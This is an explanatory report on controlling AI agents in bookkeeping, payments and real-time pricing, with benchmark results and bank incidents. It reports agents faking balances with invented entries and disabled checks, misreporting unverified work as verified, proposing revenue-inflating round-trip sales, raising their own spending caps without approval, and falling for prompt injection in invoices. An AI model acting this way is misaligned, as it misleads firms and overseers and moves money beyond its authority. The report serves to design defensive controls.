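The prompt also requires the model to treat transactions the same way as in past months. This is normal accounting practice, since figures have to be comparable from month to month, but it causes a problem when the agent's own entries become the history. If the agent books an unexplained difference as an expense in March, it can cite that entry as a precedent in April.

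Human bookkeepers also force balances. Accountants call the result a plug entry, and another commenter in the thread described the practice as really common. Penrose treated human accountants' work as correct, so AccountingBench couldn't measure how often those accountants were wrong. For a fair comparison, a firm would also need to check its old, human-made books for plug entries.

### What newer models can do

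Penrose's results are out of date, because Claude 4 and Grok 4 are several generations old and later models are much better at long tasks. But the newer tests measure different kinds of work, so they don't directly show how inaccurate a 2026 model's books would become over a year.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026) tested AI agents on building financial models, such as forecasts of a company's accounts or the valuation of a takeover. The researchers work at MIT, the financial data and analysis company S&P Global, and its subsidiary Kensho. Experts graded ten tasks without an automated judge. Human professionals averaged 77.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The agents took less than an hour per task, compared with 18.3 hours for the humans.

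The averages don't show how much the severity of the failures differed. Graders would have rebuilt from scratch one of the ten human models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. Both agents also produced forced balances. Krumdick and colleagues found balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had inserted implausible, made-up values, and checks that the agent had bypassed or built so that they had no effect. One agent replaced a standard spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows in white text. Penrose had reported the same problem in mid-2025, and it was still present in spring 2026, in stronger models doing a different kind of work.

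APEX-Accounting comes closer to daily bookkeeping. Mercor, a marketplace of experts, built it with Ramp, which sells corporate cards and finance software. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes 100 month-end and bookkeeping tasks at simulated companies, with 1,475 grading criteria, or about 15 per task. Small error rates compound across a task's criteria.

When Mercor released the test in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led nine models and met 56.4% of the criteria on average. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, and the best model passed 21.5% at least once in eight. The 2.6% figure matters more for an unattended process, because the firm gets one attempt each month and can't tell in advance whether it will succeed. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* has since listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5, which suggests fast progress, although that score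 may not use the same measure.

These scores may also be too high. A language model grades the answers against criteria written by accountants, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. Krumdick and colleagues tried a similar method, and their automated judge consistently gave agents higher marks than human experts did, even with detailed criteria. Mercor also has a commercial interest, since it offers to run the closed test for any frontier model on request (Mercor, 2026).

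Software sellers have published easier tests with higher scores. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best of 19 general models scored 77.3% on 101 accounting workflows chosen by DualEntry. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* reports a later run in which the winner still missed about one task in six. In that run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 75.3%. If the run used the same 101 tasks, the gap is about five tasks and could be chance. DualEntry takes the gap as a warning that newer models aren't always better, which is reasonable advice but needs a larger test to support it.

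DualEntry sells accounting software, and its *AI Accounting Benchmark* promotes that software's validation controls, so the company gains from the conclusion that general models need such controls. Digits has a similar interest, since it compared its own product with general models on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. Public Accountant reports that in an earlier edition of that comparison, no general model classified 70% of transactions correctly. These figures are more useful as evidence that reviewers still have plenty to correct than as a guide to choosing a supplier.

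Two simulations do run for a long time. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a fictional software company for 500 days. Only three models finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and all three did worse than a simple rule-based program. Bad decisions about prices or product quality lead to lost customers later. But the simulator keeps the accounts, so *CEO-Bench* tests long-term management rather than bookkeeping.

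The other simulation shows how books can be wrong even when every record agrees. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, had agents run six coffee businesses for 90 days. When the researchers gave two rival roasters a revenue target, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

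Each of those sales has an invoice, a delivery and a payment, and the buyer's records match the seller's, so reconciliation would not flag any of them. When the researchers calculate market prices, they exclude trades between firms that also traded in the opposite direction. A bank could use the same pattern to pick out sales for an accountant to examine. The bank should also avoid giving the agent that keeps the books a revenue or profit target.

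### Evidence that agents ignore

In the $1,240 example, the agent had all the information it needed to find the mistake, since the bank statement showed one receipt and the ledger showed two. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), suggests that agents often fail this way. It examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, and looked for the earliest mistake that led to each failure.

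In the 88 runs where the researchers could measure the timing, the original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the wrong result typically appeared after another 67% of the run. Wrong decisions despite adequate information accounted for 42% of the original mistakes, and made-up facts or results for 26%. Agents then repeated the false beliefs in plans and messages, so by the end these looked well established.

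In 72% of the failed runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Often no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified. An agent would make the same mistake if it noted an unexplained $1,240 and then marked the account as reconciled.

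Detecting errors didn't help much either. An error was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed it. Agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same bad plan. So rerunning a failed bookkeeping close may well produce the same wrong entry.

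The study also found a fault in the software surrounding the agents. In 45% of one set of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the main agent, and in nearly all of those runs the software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A bookkeeping system with that defect could report a finished reconciliation after a crash. It should report success only when it can produce the completed comparison.

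These findings have serious limits. The tasks were question answering and programming, not bookkeeping, and in nearly all of them the agents changed nothing outside their own test environment. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and the researchers report no check of whether human annotators agreed with it. The runs weren't a random sample, and all of them were failures. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and fixed the mistake are therefore missing, and a bank can't use the 88% to estimate how often its own agents would ignore a warning. The study is better evidence for where to put checks than for how often they will be needed.

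### Checks that expose a forced balance

The most important check compares the ledger with **outside records that the agent cannot edit**. The bank's statement should go directly into a store that the agent can read but not change, and separate software should compare it with the ledger. That software has to match individual items as well as totals. If each bank line can support only one receipt in the ledger, the software immediately flags the second $1,240 receipt as an exception because it has no matching bank line. When a payment processor combines many clients' payments into one lump sum, the software can accept a group of receipts if their total, minus any fee, exactly equals the bank line.

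Checking cash alone isn't enough, for the reasons above. The fund manager could send clients statements of what they owe and ask them to report errors, but a client who owes more than the statement shows has little reason to do so. Comparing the bills sent to each client with the payments received is safer. If a client was sent two bills and paid only one, the other must be unpaid, whatever the agent has written in the ledger. Each month's comparison should start by checking the opening balance, because otherwise old errors carry over into the new month.

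**A ban on unexplained balancing entries** has to be built into the ledger software, since the models in AccountingBench broke it when it was a written instruction. The software can reject any cash entry without a supporting bank line and send write-offs to an accountant. It should also check that the amount, date and name on the supporting document match the entry, because the citation errors in *FinBalance* show that a link to a document is not enough. The software can also limit a model to the client's own list of accounts, which Digits found reduced wrong classifications, according to Public Accountant.

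Small rounding differences are a sensible exception, provided the firm caps the total as well as each item. Otherwise, 10,000 differences of $1 can add up to $10,000. The agent also needs to be allowed to stop without resolving a difference. It should be able to report "Unreconciled: $1,240, cause unknown" and refer the item to an accountant, without being marked down in any ranking based on completed closes.

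Differences that nobody can explain yet belong in a suspense account, which holds items until someone works out where they should go. Recording them there is more honest than booking them as an expense, but unresolved items can pile up. **Ageing the suspense account** means listing its items by how long they have been there. A firm might expect an analyst to look at every item after five days and a manager to decide on anything older than 30 days. The list should show each item separately, because an unexplained receipt of $1,240 and an unexplained payment of $1,240 add up to zero. Each item must also keep its original date, because an agent that can clear old items and book them again could make the whole account look new.

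Finally, accountants should **sample matched items as well as exceptions**, because exceptions already get attention while false matches go unnoticed. If 0.5% of matches are false, a random sample of 60 has only a 26% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 600. A firm can make a small sample more useful by drawing more items from riskier groups, such as large sums, rarely used accounts and entries that the agent posted just before it finished the close. The reviewer should start from the source documents and read the agent's explanation afterwards, if at all.

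The accountant has to sample in both directions. Tracing ledger entries back to their documents will expose duplicates and invented entries like the sandwich, but not omissions, because a missing transaction has no entry to pick. To find omissions, the accountant has to start from bank lines, bills and contracts and look for each one in the ledger.

When a sample turns up a false match, the accountant should find the first month in which the same cause could have produced one and search forward from there. A compensating entry for the one item will correct the balance, but other clients' accounts may contain the same error.

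## Controlling what can move money

An accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry months later, but a firm that pays the wrong account usually needs the recipient's help to get the money back. Payment controls therefore have to work before the money leaves. Most date from when different people typed, checked and sent each payment, and they weaken when one piece of software does all three.

### From an invoice to a released payment

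Suppose a fund manager receives an emailed invoice for $48,000 from a regular supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. One employee creates the payment by entering the recipient, account number and amount. A second compares the entry with the invoice and approves it, and a third releases it to the bank. No employee can invent and send a payment alone, and two other people have a chance to catch a typing error.

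An AI agent that can create, approve and release payments under one login removes the protection of separating those steps, even if the log still lists all three. Three separate agents are no safer if one administrator password gives access to all their roles. If an agent uses an employee's login, it gets all of that employee's permissions, and investigators may be unable to tell which of the two made a payment. The agent should have its own login that can create payments but not approve or release them.

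Caps on individual payments and daily totals restrict the loss whatever the cause. They fail if the agent's login can also change them. Five agents with a daily cap of $100,000 each can together pay out $500,000 a day, so the firm should cap the account that the money leaves as well as each login. A process that runs around the clock needs a cap that covers any 24-hour period. If a $1 million cap resets at midnight, a fault that starts at 11 p.m. can send $2 million by 1 a.m.

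An approved-payee list restricts payments to accounts the firm has already verified. The restriction fails if the same login can both add an account and pay it. Even a well-protected list doesn't show whether the firm owes the recipient anything, so it won't stop a duplicate payment to a real supplier.

An email saying that a supplier has changed banks should trigger a call-back. An employee phones the supplier to confirm the change, using a number from the firm's earlier records and never one from the email. Even large companies with human staff fall for fake supplier requests. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man obtained more than $100 million from Google and Facebook by posing as one of their real suppliers and directing payments to his own accounts. An AI agent may take the phone number from the fraudulent message or record a call that never happened. The employee should therefore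 use a contact list that the agent can't edit, and the payment system should block the new account until that employee unblocks it.

A holding period gives people time to object. For example, the firm might refuse to pay any new or changed account for 48 hours and notify the supplier at its old address. The hold achieves little if the agent also manages the inbox that receives the replies. It can also expire before anyone returns to work, since 48 hours from Friday evening ends on Sunday evening. Counting only working hours prevents this.

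### Three approvals and $894 million

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent money to Revlon, the cosmetics company. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. The Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) describes how this happened.

Citibank administered Revlon's loan, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and for convenience Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as repaid. Staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank.

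Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. The maker entered it, the checker verified it and the approver gave final consent. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. Flexcube sent money out of the bank by default. According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", to stop it. All three wrongly believed that the "principal" field was enough. The maker filled in only that one, and the approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

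When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm. The warning didn't give the amount or distinguish interest from principal. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes". Later that evening, the maker sent him screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid. The maker saw nothing wrong because he thought the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

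At about 9 the next morning, the checker compared the previous day's debits and credits and found the missing money. Segregation of duties would normally prevent someone who released a payment from also reconciling it. The checker reported the difference promptly, but he and the approver at first suspected a software fault. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., about 20 hours after sending it.

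Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return the roughly $500 million that the lenders they acted for had received. Revlon appeared deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so returning the money would have meant giving up full repayment for a loan worth far less.

The trial court ruled in 2021 that the lenders could keep the money. It relied on a New York rule called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment if it was owed the money, did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. In September 2022, the Second Circuit set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that the rule didn't protect these lenders, because they had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't due for another three years. None of the managers who refused to return the money had asked Citibank or Revlon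 about the payment. Citibank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

The three approvals failed because all three people misunderstood the software in the same way. A fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too. The next morning's reconciliation caught the error because it used a different record, the actual movement of cash. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so a hard limit that kept payments to lenders from exceeding the cash received for them would have stopped the principal from going out the previous evening.

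### An $81 trillion credit

Citigroup made a far larger mistake in April 2024, when it credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, although this time no money left the bank (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, Financial Times).

The previous month, a check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four transactions, totalling $280, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them quickly, but they stayed stuck in its system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. A second official assigned to review the transaction also missed the error and approved it for processing at the start of the next business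 day.

The two people who were supposed to catch the error missed it. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the credit 90 minutes after it was posted. The bank reversed it several hours later and reported the near miss to two of its regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Citigroup said its controls would also have stopped any funds from leaving.

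As in the Revlon case, the second person checked the entry, and someone else found the mistake by looking at balances. A cap on the amount, even one as high as $1 trillion, would also have helped. It would have to cover the back-up screen as well as the usual one, because staff tend to use back-up systems when something has already gone wrong. An agent filling in the same form could also leave the zeros in place.

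Gandel and Franklin also saw an internal report of ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. Former regulators and risk managers told them that near misses that large were unusual at US banks, but banks don't have to report them, so nobody can make a proper comparison. Citigroup's answer was to remove more manual work. The case partly supports that, since the bank had to resort to manual entry after automatic processing failed.

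### When the checker shares the maker's mistakes

Suppose the maker, whether a person or an agent, gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. If the checker misses 5% of those errors, one payment in 20,000 goes out wrong (0.001 × 0.05). If the checker is an agent built on the maker's language model and misses 60% of them, about one payment in 1,667 goes out wrong, 12 times as many. The table applies these illustrative figures to a night of 50,000 payments.

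| Checking arrangement | Errors missed | Wrong payments released | Per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| One independent checker | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Two independent checkers | 0.25% | 1 in 400,000 | about 0.1 |
| One checker on the maker's model | 60% | 1 in 1,667 | 30 |
| Two checkers on the maker's model | about 58% | about 1 in 1,720 | 29 |

The last row assumes that about 58% of the maker's errors come from misunderstandings built into the model. Every checker on that model misses all of these and, independently, 5% of the rest, so one checker misses 60% of all errors (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.05). A second checker catches most of the other errors the first one missed, but none of the 58%. A bank that pays for a third or fourth copy of the same agent therefore gets almost no extra protection.

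People's errors can be correlated too, as the Revlon case shows. People also lose concentration, because someone checking this maker's work sees 999 correct payments for every wrong one.

Using a different model as the second reader may help, but a bank has to measure how much. In *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), two language models from different companies read records of a simulated payment agent's work, and a program compared their verdicts with the payments actually made. One model missed 35.6% of the confirmed payments, about 40 times the other's 0.9%. The totals suggest that these payments included some that the rules allowed, so the test is better evidence of how reliably the models read a record than of how well they spot fraud.

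As in bookkeeping, the checker should read the original documents, not the maker's summary. Ordinary software can compare the amount, account number and invoice number exactly, and it won't make a language model's reading mistakes. A person can then concentrate on questions software can't answer, such as whether the supplier did the work.

To estimate a checker's miss rate, the bank should use the maker's real errors, because errors that testers invent may be easier to spot. If the checker catches all of 60 real errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of them in general. If the maker makes one error per 1,000 payments, someone other than the checker would have to recheck about 60,000 payments to find 60 errors.

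### Manipulated instructions and agents that exceed their authority

Invoices, emails and chat messages can contain text that misdirects an agent. A language model receives both the user's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it doesn't always distinguish them, so a sentence in an invoice can influence a payment as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It resembles the older fraud in which a forged email deceives a clerk, except that one message may work on every copy of an agent.

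In *NOMOS* (2026), manipulated instructions succeeded in 44.1% of attempts on banking tasks against an undefended Llama model and 46.5% against a Gemma model. Newer and larger models may resist more often. *NOMOS* also tested a gate that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs, which cut the measured success rate to zero. But the scoring didn't count manipulated payments to recipients the user already knew, and some of these still went through. This is the weakness of approved-payee lists described above, and it matters most when a fraudster is already an approved supplier or controls the account of one.

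Uchibeke provides the largest test of such a gate, replaying attacks from a public contest against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Contestants had competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to make an agent at a simulated bank pay the wrong people. Where the rules allowed payments only to named recipients, the models without a separate check paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, about 0.2%. When a separate program checked each payment against the rules, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. The program still let 25,370 payments through, so it wasn't simply blocking everything.

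The result is not independent, because Uchibeke works for APort, the company that developed the check. Every attempt came from the contest, so the test can't measure how often the check would block a legitimate payment. It also didn't establish whether the permitted payments were justified. The 140 failures came from only 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session produced nearly half of them. The 0.2% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker who can repeat a method that works.

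Agents can also fall for ordinary deception by a customer. *FraudBench* (2026) tested four banking agents against simulated fraudsters. Of 17 tasks that combined several steps of a fraud, the two stronger agents withstood eight or nine and the two weaker agents only four. These are early results from one attempt per task. The test included no legitimate customers, so an agent that refused everyone would have scored perfectly.

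Written instructions reduce violations but don't prevent all of them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which isn't specific to finance, agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky cases. After the researchers added the rules to the agents' instructions, the agents still broke them in 122. The best model broke them in a quarter of its cases and the worst in 85%. A payment limit, like the ban on balancing entries, should therefore be built into the software.

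A digital signature doesn't solve the problem either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a signed mandate to prove that a payment is authorised. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that the mandate protects the payment's execution but not the reasoning before it. If misleading text influences the agent before the signature, the result is a valid mandate for a payment the user didn't want.

Some agents exceed their authority even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave ten models invoices to pay with no attacker present, and nine of them raised their own spending cap without human approval in at least one run. An agent can do this to meet a legitimate goal, such as paying every invoice on time. A spending cap is therefore not a reliable limit if the agent can change it.

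### Permissions that limit the damage

The most useful limits on an agent's permissions are those that still work when the agent is completely wrong about what it should do. An agent that pays suppliers needs to read invoices and create payments, but not to edit the payee list, change caps, alter its own permissions or read the messages that carry approval codes. Without those extra permissions, a misleading invoice can at worst cause a payment within the cap to an approved recipient.

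The firm can reduce the remaining loss by matching each payment to a debt. Before a payment goes out, ordinary software can check for an unpaid invoice with the same supplier and amount, and for a record that the goods or services arrived. Each invoice should support only one payment. These checks block duplicates and payments that a manipulated agent diverts to a known supplier the firm doesn't owe. The agent must not be able to create both the invoice record and the proof of delivery, or it could invent the debt.

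Another way to limit the loss is to keep the agent's money in a separate account. If the firm expects to pay $300,000 of invoices overnight, it can put $350,000 in the account in the evening and leave the rest of its cash out of reach. The most it can lose from the account overnight is then $350,000, even if someone sets a cap incorrectly, provided the account has no overdraft or automatic top-up.

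When a payment needs a person's approval, the request should go to a device that the agent can't control. The device should show the amount, recipient and account number exactly as the payment system will send them, rather than the agent's description. Citibank's checker might have stopped if the warning had read "$894 million to outside accounts". If anything changes after the approval, the payment system should cancel the approval and ask again.

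The payment record should show who gave the agent its authority, what limits applied and which documents it used. Gong notes that an agent may depend on a model supplier, a data provider and other agents, so a bank has to check that every important step stayed within the original authority, not just the last one. The record should also include refused payments, because a series of refusals in normal operation is a good reason to suspend the agent's login and have someone investigate. In one part of Uchibeke's test, where the rules allowed no payments, 4,960 runs produced 9,385 refused attempts, so some agents tried more than once, though they had been instructed to try.

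### When the money arrives in seconds

Citibank took 20 hours to ask for its money back and recovered about 43% of the principal without a court case. The recipients were established investment firms whose names it knew. A fraudster who receives an instant payment can move the money on within minutes. The sender's bank can ask for its return, but the recipient's bank usually needs the recipient's consent to send it back, and the account may already be empty. A firm should therefore treat an instant payment to an unknown account as lost once it is sent.

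The European Union's ten-second limit starts when the bank receives the order, so the firm has to complete any call-backs, holding periods and human approval before then. Software can still check the payment within the ten seconds. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for the rule check in earlier work. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to tell the payer whether the recipient's name matches the account number. This catches many wrong account numbers, but not a fraudster who has opened an account under a matching name.

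Many payments don't need to be instant. An invoice due in 30 days can go by a slower method that leaves time to cancel, and the payment system can require that method for any new or recently changed account. The agent shouldn't be able to choose a faster method because the sender of a message claims the payment is urgent. Instant payments remain available for verified recipients and payments with a real deadline.

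Instant payments also need tighter caps. Suppose a fault sends $2,000 to a wrong account every ten seconds, or $720,000 an hour. A cap of $100,000 an hour would block further payments after 50 of them, a little over eight minutes. But if payments resume each hour, the firm can still lose $1 million over a ten-hour night. Reaching the cap should therefore suspend the agent until someone has found the cause. This also delays legitimate payments, so the firm needs a person who can release urgent ones, such as a margin call due that night, one at a time from a separate account.

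## Checking prices that a model sets in real time

In fast markets, dealers (firms that offer to buy and sell an asset themselves) use software to set the prices they quote to clients, too quickly for a person to approve each one. Checks must either run in the fraction of a second before a quote goes out or find errors after clients have traded on them.

### From market data to a quote

For a listed share, the software collects the latest prices, estimates a fair value, and quotes a buying price slightly below it and a selling price slightly above it. The gap between the two quotes is the spread, which pays for the dealer's costs and risk. If the dealer already holds too many shares, the software lowers both quotes to attract buyers and discourage sellers.

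Options take more work. An option is the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, by a certain date. Its value depends on the asset's future volatility (how much its price will move), which nobody can observe. Dealers take options that already have market prices and work out the volatility each price implies. These implied volatilities, arranged by strike and expiry date, form a volatility surface. Software then adjusts a pricing model's parameters until its prices match the market's, a step called calibration, and uses the model to price other options. In principle, a bank has to recalibrate after every significant market move, and *Learning the Exact SABR Model* (2025) calls this step a bottleneck.

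Some pricing models have no formula, so a computer has to simulate millions of possible price paths. A neural network can learn to imitate the results. *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (Van den Berg, 2026) describes one for GJR-GARCH, a model in which falling prices raise volatility more than rising prices do. Simulations produce the distribution of returns for about 130,000 sets of parameters, with 10 million paths for each. The network learns to predict the distribution from the parameters, as a weighted sum of up to 128 bell curves. A standard formula gives the option's price under each curve, and the weighted sum of those prices is the quote.

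Simulating a set of 128 options took about 48 seconds, and a small version of the network priced them in 0.1 milliseconds. For slow models in general, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) puts the typical speed-up at 1,000 to 10,000 times.

The network was also accurate. With N paths, the typical error in a simulation's estimated probabilities is √(1/(6N)), or about 0.013 percentage points for 10 million paths. The best network's error was 7% larger. In the hardest region, where shocks to volatility fade very slowly, its error averaged about 1.7 times the simulation's, and in the worst 1% of cases it reached four to six times. But van den Berg measured accuracy against the simulated model, not the market. If GJR-GARCH describes a particular share badly, the network's prices for that share will be as bad as the simulation's.

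A low average error can also hide a few large ones. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, trained a network to price options to sell a share and tested it on 100 sets of 100,000 prices. About 0.25% of the prices were wrong by more than a third of a cent. Those errors are tiny, but the study's reasoning about testing applies to errors of any size. If a test covers N random cases, the chance that the next random case has a larger error than any of them is 1/(N + 1). A dealer that tests 100,000 prices and then quotes a million a day should expect about ten errors a day larger than any in the test. Clients who can choose which options to ask about may find more.

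Dealers also use these models to hedge, and a model that prices options accurately can still produce poor hedges. In *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance* (2026), researchers trained a network to match both option prices and their sensitivity. This cut the error in vega, the change in an option's price when volatility changes, by about 40%, but improved price accuracy only modestly. A bank that tested only the prices might not have noticed much difference between this network and one trained on prices alone.

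### How the prices go wrong

**Stale or wrong inputs** can ruin a good model's prices. Suppose a price feed freezes at $100 while the market falls to $99.50. A dealer that quotes 10 cents either side of the feed will keep buying at $99.90 and lose 40 cents a share. If clients sell it 1,000 shares at a time, 100 times a minute, it loses $40,000 a minute. Software can also misread a correct price. If a company splits each share into two, the price drops from $100 to $50 without any investor losing money, but software with no record of the split will treat the drop as a crash. Wrong prices can also trigger liquidations if the firm uses them to value clients' collateral.

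**Conditions outside the training data** are harder to judge, because a network produces a price even for inputs unlike any it was trained on. In *Joint deep calibration of the 4-factor PDV model* (2025), calibration to market data from 13 July 2016 pushed one input beyond the network's training range. The prices still matched a precise simulation, but the researchers had no guarantee that they would do so again. A firm can record the range of each input during training and switch to the slow method outside it. *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* (2025) also describes direct simulation as preferable for an isolated valuation outside the network's range. The range check should also cover combinations of inputs, since two inputs can each be within range but never have occurred together in training.

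**Prices that contradict each other** give clients a free profit even if each price looks reasonable. Suppose a dealer quotes $6, $4 and $1.50 for options to buy the same share at $100, $105 and $110, all expiring on the same day. Ignoring the spread, a client can buy the $100 and $110 options for $7.50 and sell two of the $105 options for $8. The client keeps 50 cents, and the position cannot lose money at expiry.

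Networks that fill gaps in a volatility surface can create such contradictions. Rodriguez Manzi's engineering thesis, *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026), tested three networks on 487 real surfaces for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The best network had a typical error of 0.46 percentage points of volatility, compared with 1.00 for SVI, the industry's standard formula. But the networks failed a test for contradictions at 42–45% of points, compared with 2.1% for SVI. The test overstates the problem somewhat, since simulated surfaces designed to have no contradictions also failed it at about 8.6% of points.

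Many contradictions are too small to exploit. In *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026), only about 25% of generated surfaces were free of contradictions when training did not penalize them, compared with 88.5% when it did. Even without the penalty, most of the corrections needed were smaller than half the spread, so a client would usually have paid more in trading costs than the contradiction was worth.

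The problem can be worse in a crisis. *Meta-Learning Neural Process for Implied Volatility Surfaces with SABR-induced Priors* (2025) used data from 9 March 2020, when markets were crashing at the start of the pandemic, and judged one network's prices unusable in practice because of contradictions. A second version, first trained on a standard pricing model, had none. *A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula* (2026) also found none on its test grid, using a network that only corrected a known formula. Van den Berg's design prevents contradictions for options with the same expiry, because every price comes from the same distribution. Building the rules into the model is therefore safer than relying on the network to learn them.

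**Drift** is a gradual change in the relationship between the inputs and the right price. Suppose a model prices a rarely traded bond from a bond index, and the bond loses one cent a day relative to the index. After 20 trading days the model's price is 20 cents too high, though no single day's change looked unusual.

A model that **learns from its own quotes** can prolong its own errors. Suppose two dealers quote a bond, a data company publishes the average, and one dealer's model copies that average. If the bond's value falls from $100 to $98 and the other dealer immediately quotes $98, the published average is $99. The model moves to $99, then $98.50, then $98.25, correcting half of the remaining error each time. If the other dealer's model also copies the average, both can stay at $100. A firm should therefore remove its own quotes and trades from the data before its model uses them.

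### Why an unbiased model can lose money

A dealer can lose money on a model's prices even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose an asset's fair value is 100, and the model's estimates follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The dealer buys at 0.10 below the estimate and sells at 0.10 above it. Clients who know the fair value trade only when the quote favours them.

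If the model's estimate is 99.75, the dealer offers to sell at 99.85. Clients buy, and the dealer loses 0.15. If the estimate is 100.05, the quotes are 99.95 and 100.15, and no informed client trades. Informed clients trade only when the error is larger than 0.10 in either direction, which happens on about 62% of quotes. Those errors average about 0.23 in size, so the dealer loses about 0.13 per trade after subtracting the 0.10 margin.

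This loss is easy to miss because the model's average error across these trades is still zero. The estimates that are too high cancel those that are too low. But the dealer buys when its estimate is too high and sells when it is too low, so it loses money on both kinds of trade.

The table shows the effect of adding more on each side or improving the model.

| Added on each side | Standard deviation of error | Quotes on which clients trade | Loss per trade | Loss per 100 quotes |
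|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 62% | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 32% | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 5% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 32% | 0.05 | 1.7 |

A wider spread reduces the loss mostly by preventing trades. It never makes trading with these clients profitable, because they accept a quote only when the underlying price is wrong by more than the margin the dealer has added.

Most dealers also have clients who trade for other reasons, such as a pension fund that needs cash. These clients pay the dealer 0.10 per trade on average. If all trades are the same size, the dealer breaks even when about 44% of them are with informed clients.

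But even an uninformed client can cause the same loss by comparing quotes, because the cheapest quote is often the one with the largest error. Suppose a client asks five dealers for quotes and buys from the cheapest, and the dealers' models are equally accurate and make independent errors. The winning dealer's estimate is on average about 0.23 too low, so that dealer also loses about 0.13.

Human traders have always faced this problem, but a trader on the phone might notice that three well-informed clients in a row wanted to sell, and lower the price before the fourth call. Software does this only if someone has programmed it to, and it can make hundreds of bad trades before anyone corrects the price.

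### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, used automated price estimates in a much slower market. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032.

On 2 November 2021, the company announced that it would close the business. Zillow Group (2021) reported that it had cut the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. According to Fortune (2021), it had already agreed to buy 8,200 homes by then, so closing the business couldn't stop the losses immediately.

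When Zillow paused purchases, it blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the homes, Fortune reported. Two weeks later, in November, its chief executive instead blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) also concluded that Zillow had misread the pandemic housing market and overpaid.

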